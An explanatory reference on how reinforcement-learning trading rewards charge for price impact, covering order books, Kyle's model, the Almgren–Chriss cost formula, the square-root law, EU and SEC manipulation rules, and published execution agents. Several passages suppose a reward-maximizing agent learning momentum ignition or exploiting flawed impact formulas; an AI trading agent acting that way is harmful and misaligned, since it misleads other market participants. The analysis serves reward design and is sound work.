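# Price-impact costs in reinforcement-learning trading rewards, and the manipulation they leave unpriced

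## How trades move prices and how a trading agent is rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used it to train programs that trade shares and other assets, but large orders complicate this because they move prices. A buyer who wants many shares pushes the price up and pays more for the later ones. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Designers often subtract an estimate of its cost, called an impact penalty, from the reward. They tend to borrow the estimate from models of optimal execution (the study of how to trade a large order cheaply), such as the one Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2001.

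The penalty makes sense as long as moving the price hurts the trader who moves it, but sometimes the move helps. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an agent hurriedly buys 1,000 shares, paying $100.05 on average and leaving the price at $100.10. Other programs that buy rising shares then push the price to $100.50, and the agent sells its 1,000 shares at an average of $100.45. Its price impact costs it $50 on each trade, but it still makes $400. If the designer doubles the charge for impact to $200, the agent still earns a reward of $300. The charge would have to be five times the real cost to reduce the reward to zero, and at that level the designer would overcharge every ordinary order by the same factor.

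Whether a cost term can discourage such a trade depends on where the $400 came from, and that depends on how orders move prices.

### Resting orders and the spread

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a running list of offers. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) describes how it works. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price, and it stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best offers in the book. The best bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. "The price" usually means the midpoint between the best bid and best ask. Prices move in small steps called ticks,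 typically one or five cents for shares, and when several orders rest at the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first.

In Cheridito and Weiss's example order book, the best bid is 100 and the best ask is 101. Buyers want three lots at 100, four at 99 and six at 98. A market order to sell two lots fills entirely at 100 and leaves a bid for one lot at that price. An order to sell five would instead fill three lots at 100 and two at 99, for an average of 99.60, and lower the best bid to 99. The best bid falls because the seller has used up the highest bids, not because anyone has changed their mind about what the asset is worth. Traders call a market liquid when it has many standing orders close to the current price.

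### What other traders infer from an order

Large orders also move prices because the person placing them may know something about the asset's value, and the traders on the other side have reason to account for that. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this with three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and take the other side of the orders, but they observe only the order flow, meaning the total that the insider and the noise traders want to buy, net of sales, so they can't tell which orders are the insider's.

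Given the order flow, the market makers set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value. Kyle proved that, when the random quantities follow normal distributions, the model has exactly one equilibrium in which the price responds in a straight line:

price = starting price + λ × order flow

The slope λ equals half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of noise trading. If the value has a standard deviation of $2 and noise trading has one of 10,000 shares, λ is $0.0001 per share, so net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by ten cents. Kyle calls 1/λ the depth of the market. In this example, it takes 10,000 shares to move the price by a dollar. More noise trading makes the market deeper because each order is less likely to come from someone with inside knowledge.

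The insider has to account for the slope when choosing how much to trade. If the asset is worth 20 cents more than its starting price, the best order is 1,000 shares, which moves the price ten cents on average and earns an expected $100. An order for 2,000 shares would move the price by the full 20 cents on average and earn an expected profit of zero. A trader who knows nothing about the asset's value and buys 1,000 shares to hold moves the price just as far and loses $100 on average, because the market makers cannot tell that the order carries no information. For this trader, price impact is purely a cost, and a penalty can reasonably represent it.

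Kyle's model, though, has no one who buys because the price has just gone up, and the $400 in the opening example came from such buyers. The market makers in the model respond to an order only once, by the amount it warrants on average.

### Kinds of impact

Price impact is classified either by how long the price change lasts or by what causes it. A single purchase can fall under several of the headings below.

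| Term | Meaning | Example, starting from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary impact (coefficient κ) | The extra price for demanding liquidity now; it affects only the trade that causes it | A buyer pays $100.05 a share for 1,000 shares, and the next buyer pays $100 again |
| Permanent impact (coefficient λ) | A lasting shift in price, which every later trade pays or enjoys | The purchase leaves the price at $100.10 for good |
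| Transient impact | A shift that fades gradually, so it affects later trades for a while | The price is $100.10 straight after the purchase, $100.04 a minute later and $100 within the hour |
| Direct impact | The price change from using up resting orders | The buyer takes everything on offer at $100.00, and the best ask becomes $100.01 |
| Indirect impact | The price change from other traders' reactions | Others notice the purchase and buy too, and the best ask climbs to $100.06 |

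Temporary impact can only cost the trader money. When buying raises the price permanently, the next purchase becomes more expensive, but the market value of what the buyer already holds also rises. Indirect impact can help or hurt the trader, and its direction varies from market to market.

*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far a trade moves the price, using a simulated order book in which the rate of new orders at each price depends on how many orders already wait there. Let δ be the tick, θ the chance that the centre of the book moves up a tick once a buyer has emptied the best ask, and ρ the chance that the whole book then refills afresh around the new centre. On average, a trader who buys everything at the best ask moves the midpoint by (1 + θρ)δ/2, and the next event in the book moves it by a further [θ(2 − ρ) − 1]δ/2.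 With a one-cent tick and values fitted to trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012 (θ = 0.7, ρ = 0.85), the purchase raises the midpoint by about 0.8 cents and the next event lowers it by about 0.1 cents.

Other values reverse the sign. At θ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives a further rise of 0.13 of a cent, so other traders at first follow the buyer instead of resisting. In their simulations, the price had on average fallen back 75 events later under nearly every combination of values they tried. But whoever builds the simulator chooses these values, and so decides how far other traders will go along with a push.

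For a whole order, the usual yardstick is implementation shortfall, the difference between what the order cost and what it would have cost at the price when it arrived. For a purchase of X shares that arrives when the price is P₀, Espana and colleagues write it as

shortfall = Σ (price paid × shares bought at each step) − X × P₀

If a program receives an order to buy 1,000 shares when the price is $100 and spends $100,080 filling it, the shortfall is $80. That figure includes the spread, every kind of price impact and any price drift the order didn't cause. Trading faster increases the impact but reduces the order's exposure to drift.

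### State, action, reward and policy

An execution agent is a program that decides when and how to trade a given order. Cheridito and Weiss train one to sell a fixed number of lots by a deadline. At each step it receives the state, which consists of the best bid and ask, the quantities waiting near them, recent order flow, the time, the number of unsold lots, and the queue positions of its own orders. It then chooses an action, which divides the unsold lots among a market order, limit orders at various prices, and a remainder that it holds back. It sells any lots left at the deadline with a market order.

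The reward at each step is the cash received minus what the lots sold would have fetched at the initial best bid, all divided by the size of the whole order. Summed over the sale, these rewards are a normalised form of implementation shortfall. If the initial best bid is 100 and the agent sells an order of ten lots for 996, its total reward is (996 − 1,000)/10 = −0.4. Cheridito and Weiss subtract no separate impact penalty, since a clumsy sale in their simulated market already lowers the prices the agent receives.

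The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. Training runs many simulated sales and adjusts the network so that actions that did better than average from a given state become more likely. Training does not account for why an action did well, so a higher price raises the reward equally whether the agent got it by being patient or by misleading someone.

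This agent could not carry out the trade in the opening example, because it can only sell. If other traders notice its orders and start selling too, it gets less for the rest of its lots, so being followed always hurts it. But an agent that can both buy and sell, and is rewarded for trading profit, can make money when other traders follow its purchases.

Recorded market data are the obvious material for training an agent, but they stay the same whatever the agent does. Cheridito and Weiss point out that a designer can calculate direct impact from recorded order books, by counting the resting orders a trade would have consumed, but cannot recover indirect impact, because the traders in the record never saw the agent's orders. Many reinforcement-learning studies therefore model only direct impact or leave impact out altogether. Espana and colleagues use simulation because recorded data do not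 respond to the agent. In Cheridito and Weiss's simulations, the other participants include noise traders, "tactical" traders who respond to imbalances between the two sides of the book, and a strategic trader with a position to build or unload.

An agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn that it is profitable to have other traders follow its trades, because no one in the recorded data reacts to it. If it doesn't manipulate the market in training, that is weak evidence about what it would learn in a market where other traders do react. In a simulator, it can discover only the reactions that the simulator's designers built in.

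### What regulators mean by manipulation

If the agent in the opening example set out to draw the others in, regulators would call its strategy momentum ignition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which invited public comment on how share trading had changed. A firm takes a position early, sends a series of orders and trades meant to "ignite a rapid price move either up or down", and closes the position after the price moves. It might cause the move by fooling other traders' algorithms into buying or selling more aggressively, or by setting off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The SEC thought thinly traded shares were the most exposed, because a little volume moves their prices a long way. Manipulation was already illegal, but the SEC asked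 whether it needed further tools and whether any objective signs would reliably identify the harmful strategies.

European law is more detailed. The main statute is *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2024), treats trades and orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if they hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. A trader is exempt from this part of the definition if they show both a legitimate reason and conformity with a market practice that the authorities have accepted. The article also lists specific cases. One is placing orders that create a misleading signal, in particular orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend", expressly including orders placed by algorithmic and high-frequency strategies.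 Another is buying or selling at the open or close so as to mislead investors who act on the displayed prices. Article 15 prohibits both manipulation and attempted manipulation.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) includes these practices, under the names traders use, in a list of indicators. Momentum ignition means entering orders or making trades that are likely to start or worsen a trend, and to encourage others to extend it, so as to open or close a position at a favourable price. Marking the close means trading at the reference time of a session, such as the open, the close or the settlement, to try to raise, lower or hold the reference price. Warning signs include trades near the close that are large for the market, trades with no apparent purpose except to move the price, and trades that carry a share past the level at which a related derivative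 pays out. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, so a trader who holds one can have a reason to want a particular closing price even at a loss on the shares.

The European Commission has since updated the list with automated trading in mind. Its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) say that supervisors may assess the indicators over periods shorter or longer than a day or a session, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to algorithmic trading and to less liquid instruments. For one indicator, supervisors may also consider people who hold no large position but stand to gain or lose from a price change in another way, such as through a margin call. The descriptions of momentum ignition and marking the close are unchanged. The law firm Ganado's *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*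 (2026) gives 16 July 2026 as the publication date and 5 August as the date of entry into force.

These texts treat intention differently. The Commission's description of marking the close includes the word "deliberately", and its description of momentum ignition includes a purpose, but the general definition in Article 12 depends on the effect that a trade has or is likely to have. This difference matters for a program designed only to maximize a number, although the duty falls on people and firms in either case. When a firm is responsible, Article 12 also applies to the individuals who took part in the decision, as far as national law provides.

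In mathematical finance, "price manipulation" has a separate meaning and describes a property of a model's equations. A model of price impact allows price manipulation, or dynamic arbitrage, if some round trip (a series of trades that begins and ends with the same holding) has a positive expected profit in that model. Espana and colleagues note that a model of transient impact must satisfy a condition that rules out such profits, and that this condition eliminates many otherwise convenient formulas for how impact fades.

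A trade can be manipulation in the legal sense but not in the mathematical sense, or the reverse. Suppose a trader buys shares just before the close, sells them the next morning at a loss of $100, and collects an extra $1,000 on a derivative that paid out on the closing price. A regulator could well call that marking the close, but in a model of the share price alone it is a losing round trip and so not manipulation. Conversely, an agent that finds a profitable round trip in a badly chosen impact formula has manipulated the price in the mathematical sense, but it has misled nobody because the formula doesn't include anyone who could be misled.

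## What the Almgren–Chriss cost formula charges for

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, asked how a trader who has to sell a block of shares by a deadline should spread the sales over time. In 1998, Dimitris Bertsimas and Andrew Lo had looked for the strategy with the lowest expected cost over a fixed period. Almgren and Chriss added the risk that the shares lose value while the trader waits.

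The Almgren–Chriss cost formula has one term for permanent impact and one for temporary impact, and only the temporary term depends on how the trader schedules the order.

### The expected cost of a schedule

A trader must buy X shares over N equal periods, with one trade per period, of sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_N. The midpoint starts at P₀ and moves at random between trades, with no tendency to rise or fall. Each purchase of n shares has a permanent impact of λn and a temporary impact of κn, both in dollars per share. For a sale, the impacts have the opposite sign.

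Let x_k be the number of shares bought after k trades. Apart from the random moves, the midpoint is P₀ + λx_{k−1} just before trade k and P₀ + λx_k just after it. Suppose the buyer pays the average of the two, so that each trade pays half of its own permanent impact. The expected price per share in trade k is then

P₀ + ½λ(x_{k−1} + x_k) + κn_k

Multiplying by n_k, adding up the trades and subtracting XP₀ gives the expected implementation shortfall:

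expected cost = ½λ Σ n_k(x_{k−1} + x_k) + κ Σ n_k²

Since n_k equals x_k − x_{k−1}, each term in the first sum equals x_k² − x_{k−1}². When these are added up, every square cancels except the last, which is X², and the first, which is zero. What remains is

expected cost = ½λX² + κ Σ n_k²

The permanent part is ½λX², which depends only on the size of the order, X. The timing and sizes of the individual trades don't change it, even if some of them are sales. On a round trip the final holding equals the initial one, so X and the permanent cost are both zero. The temporary part adds up the squares of the individual trades. It is never negative, and for a given order it is smallest when all the trades are equal.

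Kearns and Shi (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading*, apply the same cancellation to several traders who buy at the same time and find that their combined permanent cost depends only on their combined order. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, obtains the single-trader result for continuous trading.

### A numerical market

In the rest of this reference, the share price starts at $100, λ is $1 per 10,000 shares, κ is $0.20 per 10,000 shares, and each trade's cost includes half of its own permanent impact. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any particular share.

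| Trades | Permanent cost | Temporary cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 shares at once | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Buy 10,000 shares in ten equal trades | $5,000 | $200 | $5,200 |
| Buy 10,000 shares at once, then sell them at once | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The single purchase moves the midpoint from $100 to $101, so the buyer pays an average of $100.50 plus 20 cents of temporary impact, or $100.70 a share. Splitting the order into ten trades reduces the temporary impact to two cents a share but leaves the average midpoint at $100.50. In the round trip, the sale moves the midpoint back to $100. The trader receives an average of $100.50 less 20 cents of temporary impact, or $100.30 a share, and loses 40 cents on each of 10,000 shares.

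Suppose a designer raises λ tenfold to discourage an agent from moving the price. Both ways of buying 10,000 shares become $45,000 more expensive, but the gap between them is still $1,800, so the change gives the agent no new reason to prefer one over the other. The round trip still costs $4,000, because its permanent cost is zero whatever the value of λ.

Raising κ makes the round trip more expensive, but the agent can avoid most of that cost by trading more slowly. If it buys in ten trades and sells in ten, the cost falls from $4,000 to $400, and with a hundred trades each way it falls to $40. Almgren and Chriss also include a fixed charge per share for half the spread and any fees, which the numerical market leaves out. A charge of one cent a share would add $200 to the round trip at any speed. These costs discourage fast and frequent trading, and they depend on the size of the trades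 rather than on how the trades move the price.

If the reward values the agent's holdings at the current midpoint, the agent can show a profit that comes entirely from its own price impact. Right after the single purchase, it owns shares valued at $1,010,000 that cost it $1,007,000, for a profit of $3,000. Selling the shares at once would turn that profit into the $4,000 loss in the table. If the training episode ends before the sale, the $3,000 stays in the agent's reward.

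### Where the cancellation can fail

In Almgren and Chriss's original version, a trade pays none of its own permanent impact, and only later trades do. With ε for the fixed charge per share and the other symbols as above, their formula for a one-way order is

expected cost = ½λX² + εX + (κ − ½λ) Σ n_k²

(Almgren and Chriss write γ for the permanent coefficient and η for the temporary one, and use λ for the trader's aversion to risk.) The extra −½λ has the same form as a temporary cost, so changing the convention only changes the required value of κ. With κ at $0.70 per 10,000 shares instead of $0.20, the original version gives the same totals as the table. Kearns and Shi prove the equivalent result for their game.

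A designer who changes the convention without changing κ can create a serious error. Under the original convention with κ still at $0.20, the agent buys 10,000 shares at $100.20, the midpoint rises to $101, and the agent sells at $100.80. Its $6,000 profit comes entirely from the price impact of its own purchase. Almgren and Chriss require κ to be greater than ½λ so that their cost function has a single minimum, and the same condition rules out this profit. In their worked example, κ is ten times λ. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, charge each trade half of its own permanent impact, as the numerical market does.

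The permanent price change also has to carry over into later trades. If a designer subtracts ½λn² from the reward at each trade but replays recorded prices that don't respond to the agent's trades, the charge acts as a temporary cost. The total then depends on the trading schedule, and a round trip of 10,000 shares each way incurs the charge twice, for a total of $10,000.

Finally, λ has to stay the same throughout. *Optimal Liquidity Trading* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2005) works out a two-period purchase in which it can change. If λ in the first period is more than twice its value in the second, a buyer who cares only about expected cost does best to sell short (sell borrowed shares) first. The sale pushes the price down while it is easy to move, and the buyer then makes a larger purchase when the price is harder to move. For an order of 10,000 shares, with λ at $3 per 10,000 shares in the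 first period and $1 in the second, the paper's formula has the buyer sell 5,000 shares and then buy 15,000. Permanent impact now affects which schedule is cheapest, and the cheapest schedule involves moving the price on purpose.

### Speed against risk

With temporary impact alone to worry about, the trader should use all the available time and trade in equal amounts. Almgren and Chriss call this the naive strategy, because it ignores the risk that the price will move before the order is complete. In their model the variance of the cost is

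variance = σ² Σ (shares still to trade after trade k)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the random price change in one period. The trader chooses the schedule that minimizes

expected cost + r × variance

where r measures aversion to risk. With r at zero, equal trades are best. As r rises, the trader does more of the order early and accepts a higher temporary cost in return for less exposure. The number of shares still to trade after j of N periods is

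X × sinh(k(N − j)) / sinh(kN)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which makes the remaining order shrink quickly at first and more slowly later. The rate k increases with risk aversion and volatility and decreases with κ. It does not depend on λ when each trade pays half of its own permanent impact.

In Almgren and Chriss's worked example, a trader sells one million shares, priced at $50, over five days. The market trades five million shares a day, and the price has a daily standard deviation of 95 cents. Each 1% of daily volume the trader sells in a day lowers the price received by one bid-ask spread, or 12.5 cents. Assuming no expected drift in the price, their formulas give the following costs.

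| Schedule | Shares sold each day | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trades | 200,000 | $662,500 | $1.04 million |
| Best schedule at their chosen risk aversion | 458,000, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000 | $911,000 | $603,000 |
| Everything on the first day | 1,000,000 | $2.56 million | $0 |

Each expected cost includes the same $125,000 for ½λX². Almgren and Chriss write that the permanent coefficient gives "a fixed cost independent of path". The zero in the last row is partly an artefact of the model, which treats each day's sales as a single trade at a price known in advance.

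Real institutions seem to hurry their trades much less than in the middle row. Huberman and Stanzl report figures for 120 institutional investors between 1997 and 2001. When one of these investors traded the same share in the same direction for two to five days in a row, it traded on average only about 2% more of the total in the first half than in the second. This fits the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, since nobody observed how risk-averse these investors were.

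### A fixed order and passive counterparties

Almgren and Chriss had in mind a trader who has to sell a fixed number of shares, X. That trader pays a permanent cost of ½λX² under every schedule, so leaving it out of the comparison between schedules loses nothing. The best schedule for a sale in their basic model never includes a purchase. By contrast, an agent that chooses its own positions can build a position and then unwind it, which brings the permanent cost back to zero.

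The model represents other market participants only through its coefficients. Almgren and Chriss explain that participants lower their bids when they notice heavy selling, and the permanent term represents that response. All other price movement is random and independent of the trader's orders. The best schedule can therefore be fixed before trading begins, because nothing the trader sees along the way helps to predict later price movements.

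Almgren and Chriss later relax this assumption and let price changes be correlated from one period to the next, so that a rise can make another rise more likely. But the correlation applies only to the random part of the price change, excluding the trader's own impact, so the trader's purchases can't start a trend. An agent trained in such a market could learn to follow trends but would gain nothing by trying to start one.

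Chriss (2024), in *Optimal position-building strategies in Competition*, extended the model to several traders, noting that there had been "scant discussion" of trading in competition. Each trader's cost now depends on everyone's orders. Kearns and Shi, who study a version of this game with whole shares and discrete time steps, call the original model non-strategic. In their analysis, temporary impact makes traders want to avoid trading at the same time, while permanent impact makes each want to trade before the others.

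In the numerical market, suppose traders A and B each want to buy 10,000 shares, leaving temporary costs aside. If A buys first, the price rises from $100 to $101 and A's permanent cost is $5,000. B then pushes the price from $101 to $102, at a permanent cost of $15,000. If B goes first, the two costs are swapped. The combined cost is $20,000 in either case, which is ½λ times the square of 20,000 shares, but each trader saves $10,000 by going first.

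Kearns and Shi also find that traders who are allowed to sell tend to do so right after an opponent has bought. If A sells after B's purchase, it gets an average of $101.50 per share for shares that cost $100.50, before temporary impact. It gains $10,000 and keeps $6,000 after paying $4,000 in temporary costs. Under the single-trader formula, the same round trip would lose $4,000. Raising κ to $0.50 per 10,000 shares would eliminate the profit on these two trades, but even then, A could split its purchase and its sale into ten trades each, pay only $1,000 in temporary costs and keep $9,000.

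B has a fixed order here and would have bought anyway, so A only has to buy first. The formula has no term for B, whether B was always going to buy or bought because A did.

### The square-root law

The formula assumes that impact is proportional to quantity, and measurements of large orders disagree. Researchers call a large order that a trader carries out in many smaller trades a metaorder. On average, a metaorder of Q shares moves the price by about

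I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where σ is the share's daily volatility, V is its daily trading volume, and Y is a number that Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, put at roughly one half. For a share with a daily volatility of $2 and a volume of one million shares, an order for 10,000 moves the price by about 10 cents. An order for 40,000 moves it by about 20 cents, where a linear rule would give 40.

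The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used data identifying the trading account behind every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one trader as a single metaorder, and estimated the power of its size Q to which impact is proportional. That power would be 1 under a linear law and 0.5 under a square-root law. The average estimate was 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. When they simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly, their method again gave an average of 0.489 across stocks, so the small shortfall appears to come from the estimation. They still expect a linear response for very small orders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*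 (2026) also finds a power of one half for Apple shares, using an anonymous record of the order book.

The law partly agrees with Almgren and Chriss. Bouchaud and colleagues stress that impact hardly depends on how fast the trader executes the order, and the lasting price change in the formula is also λX at any speed. They disagree about the shape and duration of impact. In the data, impact peaks near the end of the order and then fades to a much smaller level, close to zero when the trader had no special information. Most of it is therefore transient, not permanent as in the formula.

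Temporary impact does not look linear either. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) analysed orders from Citigroup's US share-trading desks and found that it grew with the 3/5 power of the trading rate. If a single purchase of 10,000 shares in the numerical market still costs $2,000 in temporary impact, splitting it into ten equal trades reduces that cost to about $500, rather than the $200 given by the linear formula. According to a review, *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020), the same study could not reject linear permanent impact.

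Linearity may also hold for the market as a whole when it fails for single orders. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile the square-root law with the roughly linear relation, described by Kyle's model, between average price changes and the imbalance of everyone's buying and selling. Nobody has settled why single metaorders behave differently. One recent proposal, by J. F. Bonart, derives the square root from the idea that markets adapt to each participant's trading until prices are unpredictable again. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the market would have to recognize which anonymous trades belong together, which they consider implausible.

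A reward that uses the linear rule therefore penalizes small orders too little and large orders too much. If a square-root curve is set to match the numerical example at 10,000 shares, where the price moves by $1, then at 100 shares the curve gives a move of 10 cents and the linear rule gives one cent. At 40,000 shares, the curve gives $2 and the linear rule gives $4.

Putting a square root into the permanent term can make round trips profitable, because permanent impact is then nonlinear in the speed of trading. Guéant avoids this by making each trade's impact depend on how much of the order the trader has already completed, so that the price change follows the square-root curve as the order proceeds. Buying 10,000 shares along the curve above then has a permanent cost of about $6,667 instead of $5,000, but the cost is still the same for every schedule and zero over a round trip.

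## Impact costs in published reinforcement-learning rewards

An impact formula can affect an agent's training only through the reward, and designers connect the formula to the reward in three ways. Some generate prices from the formula and reward the agent with the cash it makes, so the prices already include the cost. Some replay recorded prices, which the agent's orders cannot change, and charge the agent a cost calculated from the formula. Others put the agent in a simulated market where programmed traders react to its orders, and the cost comes largely from those reactions.

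Each method can teach an agent to trade a large order cheaply. But other traders can follow the agent's purchases only in the simulated market, so that is the only place it can learn to profit from being followed.

### Prices generated by a formula

Micheli and Monod (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies*, train an agent to sell a fixed holding by a deadline. Each sale pushes the price down, and the effect then fades. If G(t) is the impact per share that remains after a time t, the price at any moment is

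price = random price − Σ G(time since the sale) × shares sold

where the sum runs over the agent's past sales. When the agent sells n shares at a price that starts at P, its reward is

reward = Pn − ½G(0)n²

This is just the cash from the sale. The squared term is there because the price falls steadily while the order fills, not as a penalty.

Suppose G(0) is $1 per 10,000 shares, half of the impact fades before the next trade, and the price has no random moves. An agent that sells 10,000 shares when the price is $100 receives $995,000. The sale lowers the price to $99, which recovers to $99.50, so a second sale of 10,000 shares brings in $990,000. The first sale costs the agent $5,000 directly and another $5,000 by reducing the proceeds of the second.

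The best schedule in this market has an exact formula, so Micheli and Monod can check the agent's trades against it. With three trades and impact that halves between them, the best schedule is to sell 40% of the shares, then 20%, then 40%. The middle trade is the smallest because the first trade lowers the price it gets, and it lowers the price for the last. Doubling G at every point in time would double the cost of impact without changing the best schedule. Micheli and Monod report that their agent, which was not given the formula, came close to the best schedule for several patterns of fading impact.

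They also assume that impact fades quickly at first and more slowly later. Under this assumption, the best way to sell never includes a purchase, whereas other patterns of decay can make it cheaper to alternate between buying and selling. The agent couldn't buy anyway, because its only actions are to sell or wait.

Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, ran a similar check on an agent that buys 1,000 shares over 20 periods. Its reward in each period is

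reward = −(shares bought × price paid + φ × (shares still to buy)²)

The second term acts as risk aversion, and a further penalty applies to any shares left unbought at the end. The starting price was $10, and each share bought or sold moved it by two cents. After 1,000 practice runs, the agent's schedule closely matched the calculated one.

Reinforcement learning can find the cheapest trading schedule when price impact follows a fixed formula. An agent in such a market can profit from its own impact only if the formula allows it, as a nonlinear formula did in a 2026 experiment.

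### Charges added to recorded prices

Espana and colleagues trace the use of reinforcement learning for execution to Yuriy Nevmyvaka, Yi Feng and Michael Kearns, who in 2006 trained an agent on historical trades to minimize implementation shortfall. In 2014, Dieter Hendricks and Diane Wilcox combined the method with the Almgren–Chriss model and let the agent adjust its schedule to market conditions. Brian Ning, Franco Ho Ting Lin and Sebastian Jaimungal later replaced the earlier lookup tables with neural networks, which can handle far more market states.

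Hafsi and Vittori (2024) point out in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* that, with recorded data, the price has to return to its recorded path after each of the agent's trades, so the agent generally experiences only temporary impact. A designer can partly work around this limitation by keeping a running total of the agent's own impact and adding it to the recorded price.

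de Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, do this with minute-by-minute data on about 400 US shares from 2022. The agent receives an order to buy or sell a set quantity, along with a standard schedule, and each minute it can trade at anything from zero to twice the scheduled rate. It pays the average price recorded for that minute, made worse by an impact that grows with the square root of its share of market volume and then fades exponentially. The reward is

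reward = −(arrival slippage + VWAP slippage + schedule deviation + 0.1 × unfinished order)

Arrival slippage is the implementation shortfall per share. VWAP slippage compares the agent's price with the volume-weighted average price of all market trades during the order. The last two terms grow with the share's volatility. On 4,900 test orders worth $21 billion, the best version of the agent had an arrival slippage of 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 5.23 for a standard schedule that follows the market's usual volume.

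The same formula determined the standard schedule's impact costs, so the comparison is fair, but the size of the saving depends on how accurate the formula is. De Witt and Pakkanen kept only the shares, about two-thirds of them, for which it explained more than 2% of the variation in one-minute returns outside the data used to fit it. Such a low figure is normal because one-minute returns are mostly noise, but it leaves plenty of room for error in the estimated cost of any one order.

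De Witt and Pakkanen also had to restrict the fading time of price impact when they fitted the formula to data. Without limits, the estimate was sometimes negative, which would mean that impact grows after a trade. They attributed this to noise and required the time to lie between half a minute and three hours. The restriction is sensible for estimating costs, but it also guarantees that the agent never trades in a market where a purchase sets off a further rise.

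A separate problem arises when an agent can move the benchmark its reward is measured against. A recorded VWAP is fixed, but in a live market a large buyer raises the VWAP along with its own costs, which hides part of its impact. A reward measured against the closing price would have the same problem.

Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, use Almgren and Chriss's formulas twice, once to adjust recorded prices and again to calculate the reward. Their agent sells one million shares in 1,000 steps, with a limit of 10,000 shares per step until the last, which sells whatever is left. Let U(q) be the expected cost of selling the remaining q shares plus a charge for risk. The reward for a step is

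reward = [U(shares left before) − U(shares left after)] / U(shares left before)

Dividing by U puts different stocks on the same scale, but it also disconnects the reward from the amount of money at stake, so making every cost and risk charge ten times larger would leave the reward unchanged. The total reward also depends on how finely the agent divides the order. If U grows with the square of the shares left, selling everything at once earns 1, while selling half and then the rest earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, whatever the two schedules cost in dollars. However, the limit on each step prevents the agent from selling everything at once.

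In tests on ten US shares, the agent had the lowest or joint lowest average shortfall on eight. For Adobe shares, it lost 0.01% of the order's value, compared with 0.46% for equal trades. But a fixed Almgren–Chriss schedule lost 0.02%, and on nine of the ten shares it achieved more than half of the agent's improvement over equal trades. The agent's clearest advantage over the Almgren–Chriss schedule was on Baker Hughes shares, where its shortfall was 0.00% compared with 0.14%. For several shares, the agent's confidence intervals overlap with those of the classical schedules, and Zaznov and colleagues don't claim an advantage on every share.

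U depends on how many shares are left, not on the price the agent obtained. Even if other traders had moved the price in the agent's favour, this reward would not have included the gain.

### Costs and trading volume in the MACE environments

The agents described so far had a fixed order to fill, but Abbade and Costa let agents choose their own positions in NASDAQ 100 stocks, using daily prices from 2010 to January 2026. They built three environments: long-only stock trading, which they call MACE (Market-Adjusted Cost Execution); trading with borrowed money and short sales; and setting portfolio weights. In each, they compared a flat fee of 10 basis points with an Almgren–Chriss cost.

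For an order of x shares at price P, with daily volatility σ and average daily volume V, the Almgren–Chriss cost is

cost = ½ασ(x/V)xP + 0.0005xP + βσ(x/V)xP

The first term is for permanent impact, the second for half the spread, and the third for temporary impact. The constants α and β scale the two impact terms, which are both quadratic in x, so doubling an order quadruples them but only doubles the flat fee. The lasting price shift from each trade halves every five trading days.

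In the stock-trading environment the reward is a version of the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the standard deviation of returns. Let z be the day's return minus its running average, divided by its running standard deviation, and let S be the running Sharpe ratio. Then

reward = s × [z − ½Sz² − η × (increase in drawdown)²]

where drawdown is the portfolio's fall from its previous peak, and s and η are constants. The cost of trading has no term of its own. It reduces the value of the portfolio, which lowers the day's return and so the reward.

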